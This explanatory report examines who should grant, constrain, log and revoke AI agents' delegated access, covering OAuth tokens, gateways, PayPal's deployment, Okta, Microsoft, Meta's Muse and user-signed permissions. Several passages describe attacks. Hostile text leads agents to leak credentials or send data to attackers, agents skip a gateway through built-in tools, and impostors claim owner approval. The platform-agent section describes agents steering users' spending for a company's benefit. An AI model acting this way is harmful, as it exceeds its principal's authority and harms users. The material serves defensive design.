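# Who should control AI agents' delegated access and audit trails

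## How an AI agent is given access and how its actions are recorded

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with limited human supervision. It may search the web, read a calendar, send messages or buy something. For anything that is not public, the agent needs delegated access, which is permission to use accounts, data or tools, within stated limits, on behalf of the person or organisation it acts for (its principal). Somebody has to issue that permission, enforce its limits, record how the agent uses it and withdraw it when it is no longer needed. The records form an audit trail, from which others can later establish what the agent did and who permitted it. One organisation can do all of this, or several can divide it among them. The division matters because whoever controls access decides what an agent can do, and whoever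 controls the audit trail controls much of the evidence if something goes wrong.

Most of the technology involved is older than AI agents. OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets people give one application limited access to another application's data without sharing a password. A typical use is letting an online calendar read an itinerary from an airline. The Model Context Protocol, a widely adopted standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data, takes its authorization rules from OAuth 2.1, a newer version of the standard that is still in draft.

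### One booking from approval to expiry

Suppose Dana asks an AI assistant to book a flight to Lisbon for at most €400, on a day when she has no meetings. Her employer, the deployer, put the assistant to work, and another company, the agent vendor, supplied it. Her meetings are in her work calendar, and a booking website has her payment card on file. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar errand in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. Dana could paste her card number into the agent's prompt and tell it to keep to the budget, but then the budget holds only as long as the model behaves reliably and nobody manipulates it. The researchers prefer to leave the card in secure storage at the booking service, where ordinary software can enforce a spending limit, and to give the agent permission to buy there.

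The harness, the program that runs the model and calls tools for it, first contacts the calendar service without a credential. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the service refuses the request and points to a document that names its authorization server, the system that issues, limits and revokes grants. The agent therefore doesn't have to guess where to apply, as Dissanayaka (2026) explains in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, and it is harder for an attacker to steer it to the wrong server. This also lets the service, rather than the agent vendor, choose the authorization server. However, the protocol makes authorization optional, so a tool can run without it.

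The harness then opens Dana's browser at the authorization server, where she signs in, sees a request for the assistant to read her calendar, and approves it. The server returns a code, which the harness exchanges for an access token, a string of data that carries the grant. Dana's password never reaches the agent. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes this exchange. Engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division, Okta and other companies wrote it as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. In their version, the agent also proves its own identity before it receives the token. The draft would keep every credential away from the language model too, because hostile text on a web page could otherwise induce the model to reveal one. A working group of the task force has since adopted the draft as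 a basis for its own.

The token covers a named service, a short list of operations and a fixed period. Naming the service helps prevent the token from being misused at other services. If the calendar and an expenses system both accept tokens from the same authorization server, a dishonest calendar service could present the token it received from Dana's assistant to the expenses system. The protocol therefore requires each service to reject any token that the server issued for a different service.

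The harness attaches the token to every request. Inside a company, the request may first reach a gateway, which all agent traffic must pass through. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends a familiar arrangement in which the gateway intercepts the request and a separate service compares it with the company's policy and returns a decision. The calendar then checks the token separately. If the assistant tries to add the flight to Dana's calendar with a token that only allows reading, the calendar refuses the request and identifies the missing permission, which the harness can then request from the authorization server.

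Buying the ticket requires more care than reading a calendar, so the authorization server can send a separate approval request to Dana's phone while the agent waits or does other work. Kasselman and colleagues insist that the confirmation must lead to a grant from the authorization server, so an "allow" button in the agent's own window is not enough. Once the order reaches the booking site, several of the site's internal systems may handle it. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that these systems use a transaction token, which contains the amount and works only for that transaction, so that a thief who finds it in a log file cannot use it to buy a more expensive ticket.

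Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South describes in the OpenID Foundation paper, adds evidence of what the buyer wanted. Dana signs an "Intent Mandate" containing her instructions and later a "Cart Mandate" for the particular ticket. If she authorised the purchase in advance, the agent may produce the Cart Mandate for her, provided the ticket meets her conditions exactly. Whether she gets a suitable ticket then depends largely on how well she wrote the conditions. If she specified only "at most €400", the agent could buy a flight with two changes and a night in an airport.

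Each system along the way can write its own account of the booking. The harness usually logs the model's steps. The authorization server can log Dana's approval, the gateway can log the requests that pass through it, and the booking site has a record of the sale. Kasselman and colleagues set a minimum for what such records should contain:

- the agent's identifier, and the person or system it acted for;
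- the tool or resource, the action requested and the decision;
- the time, and a number that links entries about the same transaction;
- any assessment of risk that affected the decision;
- any later revocation or other remedy, and its cause.

They also require "tamper-evident" records, in which later changes leave a trace. They make the deployment itself responsible for producing these records, under its own retention policy.

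The grant ends when the token expires, or earlier if somebody revokes it. A long task can outlast its token, so the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which lets the harness obtain new access tokens without asking Dana again. But under OAuth she consents only once, at the start, and as Dissanayaka points out, the agent may act hundreds of calls later in ways she didn't foresee. Early revocation is harder than expiry because it requires notifying every service that might still accept the token. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a protocol for passing on security events, can send these notices in near real time. South also suggests limiting a credential to a set number of uses. A grant that covers only one purchase limits the harm even if the revocation arrives late.

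### Four powers and the parties that could hold them

Dana's booking depends on four powers that people often treat as one.

| Power | What it covers in the booking | Parties that could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Granting | Approving calendar access and the purchase; issuing the tokens | User, deployer, agent vendor, identity provider, website |
| Constraining | Setting the €400 limit; blocking requests that exceed it | User, deployer, agent vendor, identity provider, website |
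| Logging | Recording the approval, the requests and the sale | Any of these, or an outside log keeper |
| Revoking | Cancelling the grant; refusing further requests | User, deployer, agent vendor, identity provider, website |

The identity provider is the organisation that signs Dana in and confirms her identity to other services. It often runs the authorization server as well, but the Model Context Protocol also allows the website to run one alongside its own service. South and colleagues suggest that agent vendors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also act as identity providers for their own agents, or work with an existing provider. A deployer can set policy for all its staff and enforce it at a gateway. An outside log keeper can receive a copy of each record without being able to permit or stop the agent's actions.

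Several parties can share a power, and the party that makes a decision may not be the one that carries it out. If Dana decides to withdraw her permission, the authorization server has to cancel the grant and the booking site has to stop accepting the token. Her control therefore depends on how well the operators of these systems do their part. An operator is the organisation that runs a system that grants access, enforces limits or keeps the log.

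The standards leave the arrangement open. Kasselman and colleagues say that one component may perform all the functions of agent identity management, or several systems may divide them. A sensible defence against credential theft can still leave all four powers with one operator. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes "token vaults", which hold the real credentials and give the agent only a reference to them. In one version, the vault calls the outside service on the agent's behalf, so the agent holds nothing worth stealing, and cancelling the reference cuts off its access. Whoever runs such a vault is also well placed to set the agent's limits and write the log.

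### The delegation credential

South and colleagues distinguish authentication, authorization and auditability. Authentication confirms the identity of a person or program. Authorization determines which actions and resources that identity may use. Auditability lets all parties inspect claims and credentials and verify that nobody has altered them. For Dana's flight, authentication establishes that the request comes from her assistant, authorization determines whether the assistant may buy a ticket, and auditability lets the booking site or Dana check the credentials afterwards. Auditability in this sense does not establish that the records include every relevant event.

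Their proposal is a credential that a website can check before it deals with an agent. It combines three tokens:

- The user's ID token carries information about Dana, and is the same kind of token that people already use for everyday logins.
- The agent-ID token identifies the assistant and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
- The delegation token refers to both of the others and states what Dana allows the assistant to do. It should include an expiry time or an address for checking revocation, and it may include addresses for logging.

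Dana signs the delegation token herself. In an ordinary OAuth exchange, the booking site relies on the authorization server's statement that she approved, so her signature adds evidence that the server did not create. Describing the agent's limitations in its credential is also useful. In one hypothetical case, a text-only agent logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it the full record, including a video assessment that it cannot process, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat on the agent's diagnosis. A credential that disclosed the limitation could have prompted the portal to request a human review.

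People state limits in plain language, but software enforces them better as exact rules. South and colleagues therefore want a language model to translate an instruction into structured permissions, which the user reviews and conventional software enforces. They prioritize limits on resources, such as particular folders or accounts, because resources are easier to list than acceptable tasks. The limits hold even if an attacker fools the agent. The translation is the weak point because a user can miss a subtle mistake in a long policy, and hostile text may influence the model that drafts it.

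The design also reduces privacy, which matters when deciding who should run it. Websites check the tokens through the user's identity provider, such as Google or Facebook, and that provider can then track a person's agents across services. One alternative is verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a website can check without always consulting a central provider and that let the holder disclose only the necessary part. Developers would have to rebuild features that existing login systems already have, including renewal and revocation. According to the paper, hybrids of the two approaches will probably be the most practical.

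### Separating the agent from the person

Much of an audit trail's value depends on a small detail in the token. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define an "act" (actor) claim, a field that identifies whoever is acting for the subject of the token. A token for Dana's purchase might contain the following:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://flights.example.com",
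  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-agent-17" },
  "scope": "flights:book",
  "exp": 1796400000
}
```

Here "iss" is the issuer, "aud" the service that may accept the token, "scope" the permitted operation and "exp" the expiry time. The "sub" field names Dana as the person whose authority the token carries, and the "act" field names the assistant. The booking site can copy both fields into its log to record that travel-agent-17 bought a ticket for dana@example.com.

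Without the "act" line, the token identifies Dana alone, so the site's entry for a ticket the assistant bought would match the entry for one she bought herself. If she disputes the charge, nobody can tell from that log whether she made a mistake, the assistant exceeded its instructions or a thief used her credentials. Jones and colleagues call it delegation when a token identifies both parties and impersonation when it identifies only one, and they let the authorization server decide whether to issue a token that names both.

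In practice, services often log an agent's calls as if the user had made them, according to South's paper for the OpenID Foundation. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed strings that give access to a service. A shared key is worse in one respect than logging the agent as the user, because the log may identify neither the person nor the particular agent.

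The "act" claim is one way to fix this. Kasselman and colleagues put the user in "sub" and the agent in another standard field, "client_id", which achieves the same separation for a single agent. Using different fields makes it harder to combine logs from several services. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes common rules because existing standards have no consistent way to represent the acting agent across different types of token. None of these fields helps when an agent clicks and types on a website in a browser session that Dana has already opened. The site then receives no delegation token and has almost no way to tell the agent's clicks from hers.

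### Hand-offs from one agent to another

Dana's assistant might pass parts of the job to other agents, such as one that compares fares and one that pays. Under the usual rule, each agent may pass on some or all of its own permissions but can't add any. The fare agent needs Dana's travel dates but not her card, so the assistant gives it only the dates. An attacker who compromises the fare agent would then get the dates but not the card.

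Access tends to spread between agents unless someone deliberately limits it. An essay published by O'Reilly, whose author is developing a protocol for this problem, describes a finance assistant with access to a customer database that asks another agent to summarise recent transactions. The second agent then works on customer records even though no policy gave it access, which the essay calls a "ghost permission". Zhou and Zhang (2026) stress in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. Dana's consent to let the assistant read her calendar does not cover sending her appointments to an airline.

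The O'Reilly essay also describes a case that complicates the subset rule. A payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent passes the request to a banking agent. Only the banking agent should be able to move money, so it holds a power that the bookkeeping agent lacks. The subset rule still applies to the authority passed down from the payer, but it doesn't cover powers that an agent holds in its own right, so the bank needs separate rules for whose requests may trigger those powers.

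Engineers have two main ways to narrow a permission, and they distribute control differently. With token exchange, the assistant asks the authorization server for a weaker token for the payment agent. The server can apply policy to each hand-off, and revocation is simpler, but each exchange adds delay and shows a central party who delegated what to whom. Other token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the assistant add restrictions to its own token without contacting the issuer. Later holders can restrict the token further but cannot widen it. The agents don't need a central party at each step, but South calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved because there is no clear way to cancel all the tokens that agents have already passed along.

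Token exchange also has gaps. By default, the exchange does not link the new token to the old one, so cancelling Dana's original grant may not cancel the payment agent's token. An authorization server can nest "act" claims to show the chain of agents, but Jones and colleagues let a service base its decision only on the current actor and the token's main fields, with earlier agents listed for information. The existing rules also don't specify how to preserve and validate the chain across successive exchanges. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. Even with a perfect chain, services may name permissions differently. One may use "flights:book" and another "travel:purchase", and Otsuka and colleagues note that services share no vocabulary for working out which is narrower.

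South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent translate its instructions into exact terms before it starts. An accounting agent might reply that it understands its task as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and the user or the delegating agent would approve and log that interpretation. This catches misunderstandings early, but it relies on the receiving side to enforce the limit. South and colleagues acknowledge that the receiving side's reliability then becomes critical.

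### Three scales of "one operator"

Putting agents under one operator can mean very different things. At the smallest scale, the operator is one system inside a firm. Dana's employer signs its staff in, sends their agents' requests through one gateway and keeps the log. This system covers only the employer's own staff, agents and accounts. South finds that existing standards work well in this setting, where a single administration controls the identities and the rules, but begin to fail when agents cross into other organisations.

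One vendor can also run the identity system for many firms. Microsoft and Okta have begun to sell products that register, approve and audit agents much as companies already manage employees' accounts. Each customer may set its own policy, but they all depend on the vendor's software, so a fault or a change of terms can affect thousands of firms at once. So far these products work together only in limited ways, which makes it harder to combine them or switch vendors.

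The largest version would be a gatekeeper for much of the web. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, lets an agent platform sign its web requests so that sites can verify where they come from. Its backers include companies that protect or host large numbers of websites, such as Cloudflare and Vercel. Each site could check signatures and apply its own rules, but if a great many sites let the same company decide which agents to admit, that company would become a gatekeeper. Although Dana's employer can change its identity vendor at some expense, an agent refused by such a gatekeeper would lose access to a large share of the web, whatever its principal or deployer preferred. A hospital's reasons for sending its own agents through one gateway therefore do little to justify control on that scale.

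## The case for one central operator

Suppose one of a company's AI agents starts sending customer files to an unknown address. If the agents hold the keys to each service themselves, the security team has to find every key this agent used, cancel them one by one, and reconstruct events from logs in several formats. Cancelling a key that several agents share also cuts off the others. If all agents reach their tools through one gateway, the team can cut off the agent there and search one log. The company also has only one set of rules to write and correct.

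Central control is more useful for agents than for ordinary software. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) points out that reviewers can inspect a conventional program before it runs, whereas an agent chooses its tools as it goes and reacts to whatever it reads. Employees can also connect an agent to new tools without an engineer checking the combination. A hidden instruction in a support ticket could then make the agent send data from an internal database to an attacker.

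Models differ widely in how well they resist manipulation. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios. A model failed a scenario if it made the dangerous tool call in any of five runs. Among the 14 models that completed every scenario, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half. A deployer that uses agents from several vendors would therefore get different protection from each, while a rule at the gateway applies to all of them.

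### How a gateway handles a tool call

Take the moment when Dana's assistant tries to buy a ticket for €380. Designs differ in detail, but the call typically goes through these steps:

1. The harness sends the call to the gateway rather than to the booking site. The call names a tool and its arguments, here the flight, date and price.
2. The gateway verifies the assistant's own credential and the token that identifies Dana.
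3. It sends the agent, user, tool, arguments and session details to the service that checks requests against the deployer's policy, known as the policy engine.
4. The policy engine allows the call, denies it or holds it for a person to approve.
5. The gateway or the policy engine writes a log entry with the request and the decision.
6. If the policy engine allows the call, the gateway attaches a short-lived credential and forwards it to the booking site.
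7. The result returns through the gateway, which can log the outcome and strip out formatting that attackers use to hide instructions.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage cloud systems, includes a sample policy. Agents may read data within their own area, but they need a person's approval for disruptive changes to live systems, and they may never reduce a service to zero running copies.

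The central operator's log covers every call because every call passes through the operator. *Mandato* (2026) describes this coverage as "architectural rather than contractual". The deployer doesn't have to rely on each agent's developers to write good logs, or ask them to change their code. This helps most when agents delegate to each other. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls within seconds, and tracing any harm to one agent means matching log entries from all the agents involved.

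All of this depends on agents having no way around the gateway. Kodathala connected two agent programs to a gateway but left their built-in file, web and command-line tools switched on. The model used the built-in tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. A deployer can switch those tools off, or put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. Kodathala considers it safest to keep all passwords and keys at the gateway, so an agent that bypasses it has nothing to log in with.

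A deployer may also need several checkpoints, since a coding agent on a laptop and a purchased assistant in the cloud may use different routes. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested whether one policy had the same effect at four checkpoints in Oathpost, a system Shaw built. The decisions and records matched in all 1,865 comparisons per run. However, five other test cases exposed a defect: the checkpoint for coding agents never sent those cases to the policy engine. A deployer therefore has to test a policy at each checkpoint, even if it only has to be written once.

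### When the gateway breaks

When a gateway crashes or loses contact with its policy engine, it can either fail closed, refusing any call for which it has no decision, or fail open, letting the call through, perhaps with an alert. If it fails closed, Dana gets no ticket until someone repairs the system, but if it fails open, the assistant could buy a €900 ticket unless the booking site enforces its own limit.

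*Faramesh* (2026) describes a design in which a crash or timeout always leads to denial. Oathpost fails open with an alert by default, so a deployer that turns on enforcement must change a second setting to make the system fail closed. That setting determined how serious the defect in Shaw's test was. The checkpoint refused the call but recorded no decision when the system was set to fail closed. When it was set to fail open, the checkpoint let the call through, and only a counter of missing evidence went up.

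The choice can differ from one component to the next. Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, describe the gateway they built at PayPal for AI models from several vendors. They decided separately what should happen when each part fails:

| Failure | Result |
|---|---|
| The service that checks identity and policy is down | The gateway rejects the request |
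| A check for sensitive data cannot finish | The gateway does not send the request |
| A new version of the policy fails to load | The last working version stays in force |
| The service that collects performance data is down | Requests continue as normal |

The reasoning is that an access rule must hold during an outage to count as a rule, but a fault in monitoring shouldn't stop everyone's work.

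Failing closed makes the gateway a single point of failure, because every agent stops when the gateway does. PayPal runs its gateway in several regions and reports 99.999% availability, which would mean about five minutes of downtime over a full year. Another approach is to place local gateways near the agents, with stored copies of the permissions. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) examines this for agents that must keep working while disconnected, and concludes that the safety argument for the central system then no longer applies directly. For example, a local gateway might still honour a permission that the deployer has revoked.

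### The aiAuthZ test

Kodathala's gateway runs on a separate machine to which the agent has no credentials, so an attacker who takes over the agent cannot rewrite the gateway's rules. Kodathala tested it on 11 realistic failure cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email, chat, files and a command line. Kodathala rebuilt each case as a scenario, gave six models access to the dangerous tools, and assigned the requester a realistic role, such as someone other than the agent's owner. The gateway then applied its rules to the models' tool calls.

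Seven of the cases were in scope because they were failures of identity or authorization. In each, the agent trusted a message, a document or another agent and did something that no authorized person had requested. Two more, an endless loop and exhausted storage, call for limits on rate and size. Kodathala placed the last two outside the gateway's scope. In one, an owner ordered a destructive action and was entitled to do so. The other depended on a content decision by the model's provider.

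Across the seven authorization cases, the models made the dangerous call in six of 42 combinations of model and case, and the gateway blocked all six. Six calls is a small number, and one person designed the system, wrote its policy and ran the test. We would also expect a gateway to block calls that its policy forbids. Removing parts of the design gave a more informative result.

For that comparison, Kodathala used nine cases, the seven above and the two about exhausted resources. The full design blocked all nine, while rules on arguments alone blocked four. In the other five, an attacker posed as someone with more authority and used a tool that the real owner also needed, such as the command line. A command looks the same whoever requests it, so rules on arguments must either allow or forbid it for everyone. Kodathala reimplemented the logic of a rival design instead of running the original,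 so the result supports checking identity but doesn't rank the two products.

The full design tells the two people apart by checking who sent each message. The user's software signs each message with a secret key and adds the time and a single-use number. Each tool call must refer to the latest verified message, and the gateway applies the rights of the person who signed it. If a guest writes "the owner has approved this", the agent may act on this claim, but the call still has only the guest's rights.

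This does not help when hostile text steers an agent that is working for its real owner, because the agent's call then has the owner's rights. Only rules on the call's arguments can stop it, and they can also block legitimate work. In a simulated banking test, a list of approved payees and similar rules blocked seven calls that served the attacker. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. No attack had succeeded against either model without the gateway, so on this test it mostly made the agents less useful. Kodathala also acknowledges that an attacker who fully controls the gateway's machine defeats the design.

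### What PayPal's engineers learned

PayPal runs a large working example of central control, a gateway that controls which AI models an application may call. It covers more than 12,000 developers and 100 models. A companion system controls tools, and engineers are still extending the gateway to cover tool calls. Before the gateway, applications connected directly to vendors. Vendor keys spread through many applications, and PayPal had no central place to revoke them and could not reliably link a call to the person who authorised it. The gateway now handles the vendors' credentials, and developers have only an internal one. In a benchmark of its core functions, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds to a request.

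Putting all traffic through one point gives the operator a chance to log everything, but the software can still miss some of it. An early version of the log held usage records in memory and silently lost some when the queue filled up, the program shut down or a user disconnected too soon. The engineers moved the records to the access log of the proxy, the program that all requests pass through. The proxy still writes entries when the policy service is down, but a crash can lose a few seconds of them.

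A mistake in a central rule can also stop work across the whole company. PayPal therefore runs new spending rules in "shadow mode" first, so the gateway calculates what each rule would do without blocking anyone. Managers of a business unit can switch off a model for their own staff, but they cannot restore one that the central administrators have locked. Changes to a unit's spending limits may need central approval, and nobody may approve their own request. Several people can therefore share the authority to set rules even when enforcement is central.

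Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge the main drawback: "Centralizing access also concentrates risk". The gateway handles credentials for every model provider, which makes it a valuable target. They argue that its security must meet the standard required by the most sensitive work that passes through it.

### Three candidates for the central role

The deployer has the most direct claim to control, since the accounts and data are largely its own. It also knows its staff. PayPal, for example, ties its rules to reporting lines, so an employee's access and budget change automatically when a team moves. The deployer stands to spend less and gain a stronger position with suppliers, because it can switch model vendors without rewriting applications. The same system gives management a detailed record of each employee's use, which employees might not welcome.

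Identity vendors argue that most deployers need outside help. According to Okta (2026), companies buy 76% of their AI applications and often cannot change the code. IT staff often resort to fixed passwords or keys, which tend to grant too much access. Okta's planned Agent Gateway would hold the real credentials, issue short-lived ones and cut off a single agent without disturbing the rest. Okta presents itself as "independent, vendor-neutral", in contrast to tools that manage only one supplier's agents. In July 2026 the gateway was available only as a research release, on request.

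Okta sells central control, so it isn't neutral about it, though it may be neutral between agent vendors. It claimed to be "establishing the industry standard" when it announced its blueprint for agent security. Its chief executive, Todd McKinnon, described a growing opportunity in agent identity in an interview for *Okta Sees 'Breakout Quarter' With Partners Amid Agentic Identity Push* (Alspach, 2026). The number of Okta's AI customers doubled in the quarter to October 2026, according to *Okta(OKTA.US)Q3电话会* (金融界, 2026).

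Microsoft makes a similar case for Agent 365, its system for managing agents. Microsoft (2025) proposed a registry as "a single source of truth", where administrators could quarantine agents they had not approved. Microsoft (2026) argued that security teams cannot govern agents they cannot see, and the company began connecting the registry to Amazon's and Google's agent platforms. Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month when bought separately, so Microsoft earns more when customers use it for more of their staff.

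Microsoft also supplies agents, including Copilot, and its documents contain much of the case for letting an agent vendor run the controls. A vendor can design the agent, its identity and its working environment together. Microsoft, for example, offers agents their own cloud computers, with the same security controls that companies use for employees. A vendor may also have a record of the intermediate steps that led an agent to buy a ticket, while a gateway receives only the call to buy it. Okta's *AI agent governance* points out that ordinary logs may omit those steps.

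The agent vendor has the strongest conflict of interest. It profits when customers use its agents, and a restriction or an embarrassing log entry can reduce that use. If it also manages competitors' agents, as Microsoft does, it gains when its own are the easiest to approve. A deployer has less reason to favour one supplier's agents, and an identity vendor that sells no agents has none to favour.

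### From one firm to thousands

Some of the arguments for a gateway inside one firm apply equally to a vendor that serves thousands of customers. Many deployers could not build what PayPal built, and a specialist can spread the cost across its customers. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared gateway that Alibaba Cloud runs in five regions. Separate tool services had often duplicated each other's login and permission code and enforced access inconsistently, so the gateway took over login and permission checks. The evaluation covers how well agents choose tools, how accurate the gateway's recommendations are and how much delay it adds, but not what customers would lose in an outage.

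The other advantages change when one vendor serves many firms. A firm benefits from one policy because it has one set of responsibilities, but a hospital and a travel agency need different rules, and a vendor serving both has to keep them separate. A combined log could help trace an attack across many customers, but only the vendor could search all of it, and a single fault could expose many firms' records. Errico and colleagues cite a bug in the tool server of Asana, a maker of project-management software, that exposed data across customers' accounts. Revocation remains quick, but the customer depends on the vendor to carry it out and not to cut off agents by mistake.

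Moving to one central operator changes availability the most. Suppose 1,000 firms each run their own gateway, and each gateway is down for one hour a year. Most of those hours fall at different times, so a firm whose agents have stopped can usually turn to a supplier or competitor whose agents still work. If all 1,000 firms use one vendor that is down for one hour a year, each firm still loses an hour, but they all lose it at the same time. A good vendor may have fewer outages than a typical firm running its own gateway, so each customer can be better off even as the risk of simultaneous failure grows. Letting agents bypass the gateway during an outage, known as failing open, would keep them running but remove the gateway's limits at every customer at once.

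Customers can reduce this dependence by keeping some checks outside the gateway. In separate guidance on agent permissions, Microsoft advises that each service an agent reaches should recheck the agent's role and permissions on every call, even if a central system has already approved the call. A spending limit at Dana's booking site would still apply if the vendor made a mistake, provided the site receives the limit in a form its own software can check.

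## The case for control by the user

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that people should control the agents they let into their email and bank accounts. If the agent belongs to a technology company, the company may profit from what it learns or buys. This puts the user in a weaker position than a hospital that protects its own accounts by sending its agents through its own gateway.

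### The argument against platform agents

Kapoor and colleagues predict that even if people start with separate agents for email, groceries and investments, these will merge, from the user's side, into one "digital concierge" that handles most of what a person does online. Whoever controls the concierge would then stand between that person and almost every shop, news site and service.

Kapoor and colleagues expect large platform companies to control AI agents by default. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft already have the users and data about how those users work, and they need a return on the billions they have spent on AI. They can also buy smaller rivals or undercut them. Companies such as OpenAI might displace them, but Kapoor and colleagues think these newcomers want to become platforms too.

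The next premise is that a platform does not represent the user alone. Unlike a lawyer, who represents one client, a platform deals with both buyer and seller, sets the terms on which they meet and takes a share. It may also stop them from dealing directly, as eBay does when it blocks attempts to exchange contact details. A platform agent, the paper's term for an agent that such a company controls, would act in the company's interest even when that differs from the user's.

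Agents would also let the company influence people far more precisely than targeted advertising does. Targeted advertising relies on patterns across billions of people and usually has little effect on any one of them, whereas an agent that has read someone's email for a year has detailed information about that person. The company could also use the agent to steer their spending. If Dana books her own flight, she can compare prices on several sites, but if a platform's agent books it, she may never see a cheaper ticket from an airline that doesn't pay the platform.

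The same knowledge makes it hard for Dana to leave. A new agent would have no record of her habits, so it would serve her worse at first, and a company can widen the gap by making its other services work best with its own agent. This lock-in can occur even if the company never reads the agent's memory, because Dana loses that memory when she switches unless she can take it with her.

The least certain part of the argument is the assumption that platforms will do the harm they could do. A company that wants access to people's bank accounts has a reason to behave well, at least until those people depend on it. Kapoor and colleagues reply that an alternative would be worth building even if only some of these harms occurred.

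Their alternative is the agent advocate, an agent that its user controls and that has no competing obligation to a platform. It could run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user can see what it does and which data it collects. It might read several social networks and bring back only the posts, leaving the advertisements and tracking behind. Kapoor and colleagues treat advocates and platform agents as two ends of a range, and they ask for three measures to move products towards the advocate end:

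- Public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own. An advocate built on a closed model depends on a supplier that can change its terms. Models that anyone can download reduce this risk, but capable ones may need more computing power than people have at home.
- Open standards for interoperability and safety. These include credentials that link each agent to a person or company who can answer for it, common protocols for communication between agents, and clearinghouses, which are independent servers that secure transactions and offer a remedy for misconduct.
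- Market regulation that stops platforms from shutting out rival agents, for example through competition law.

The clearinghouses fit poorly with the rest of the case for user control, because an agent that no clearinghouse accepts could do little business. Kapoor and colleagues reply that a clearinghouse would have one function, while platforms combine many. Having a single function would limit a clearinghouse's power, but agents would still depend on a central party's decision.

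### What users of Muse and ChatGPT control

In September 2026, Meta and OpenAI launched agents with broad access to people's accounts. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up its agent, Muse, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through any accounts a user connects. OpenAI had opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

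*Introducing Muse* (2026) describes the controls on Meta's AI agent, Muse. Muse runs on a separate virtual computer in the cloud, which also stores the user's data and credentials. Users choose which apps it connects to and how much access it gets, so they can let it read their email but not send any. A second program, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse does on the internet, and it asks the user when necessary. Muse also checks with the user before it sends an email or buys something. Users can disconnect a service at any time and see a "complete audit trail" of what Muse has done and plans to do.

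Users therefore choose the limits, but Meta runs the system that enforces them and keeps the log. Meta says it doesn't share conversations or data from the virtual computer with its advertising systems. That counts against the prediction about surveillance, but users have to trust Meta to keep its promise. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* cites a WIRED report that Meta could technically access the data, although company policy forbids it. Users who don't want their interactions used to train Meta's models have to opt out.

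At the launch, Meta promised a stricter version for later in 2026, which would encrypt the whole virtual computer with a key that only the user holds. Meta could no longer read the data, and Muse would come closer to the encrypted private cloud that Kapoor and colleagues propose. The key would keep users' data private, but it would not ensure that Muse picks the best flight for them, because Meta would still supply the agent. Meta's announcement did not mention a way to export the audit trail or move Muse's memory to another service.

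Users set up a dot inside ChatGPT, where they connect apps and manage its tasks and controls, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help pages. Connecting an app to ChatGPT generally involves two sets of permissions. The user approves one with the account provider, such as Google, and ChatGPT's own settings determine when it may read from the account or act in it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT's settings don't change the access the provider has granted.

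Suppose Dana grants ChatGPT permission at Google to read and send her email, then tells ChatGPT only to read it. If a fault made ChatGPT try to send an email, Google would still accept the request. She would be safer if she refused the sending permission at Google. Connected accounts can also add to lock-in. According to OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*, information from connected Google apps may help personalise ChatGPT if the user has switched on its memory. That makes ChatGPT more useful and harder to replace.

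### Permissions signed with the user's own key

A stronger form of control would let Dana issue permissions herself, without an authorization server that could refuse or cancel them. On her own device, she would create a private key to sign permissions and a linked public key that anybody can use to check her signature. A booking site could then verify a permission without asking Google, Meta or any other provider.

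Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *NostrAgent*, built a prototype that works this way. Users and agents publish signed messages through relays, which are servers that can store and forward the messages but cannot forge them. A flight booking might go as follows:

1. Dana signs a permission that names the assistant's public key, what it may do, when the permission expires and how many further hand-offs she allows.
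2. The assistant signs a narrower permission for a payment agent, with a reference to Dana's.
3. The payment agent contacts the booking site, which gets both permissions from a relay or from its own stored copy.
4. The site works back through the chain to Dana. At each link it checks the signature, confirms that the new permission is no wider and lasts no longer than the one before, and confirms that the right agent signed it.
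5. If Dana wants to withdraw access, she publishes a replacement marked "revoked". Every permission further down the chain then fails the check.

Checking a chain of four permissions took 0.06 milliseconds, and a revocation reached all three test relays in about a third of a second. But a site that relies on a stored copy, like a disconnected gateway, won't receive the revocation until it reconnects.

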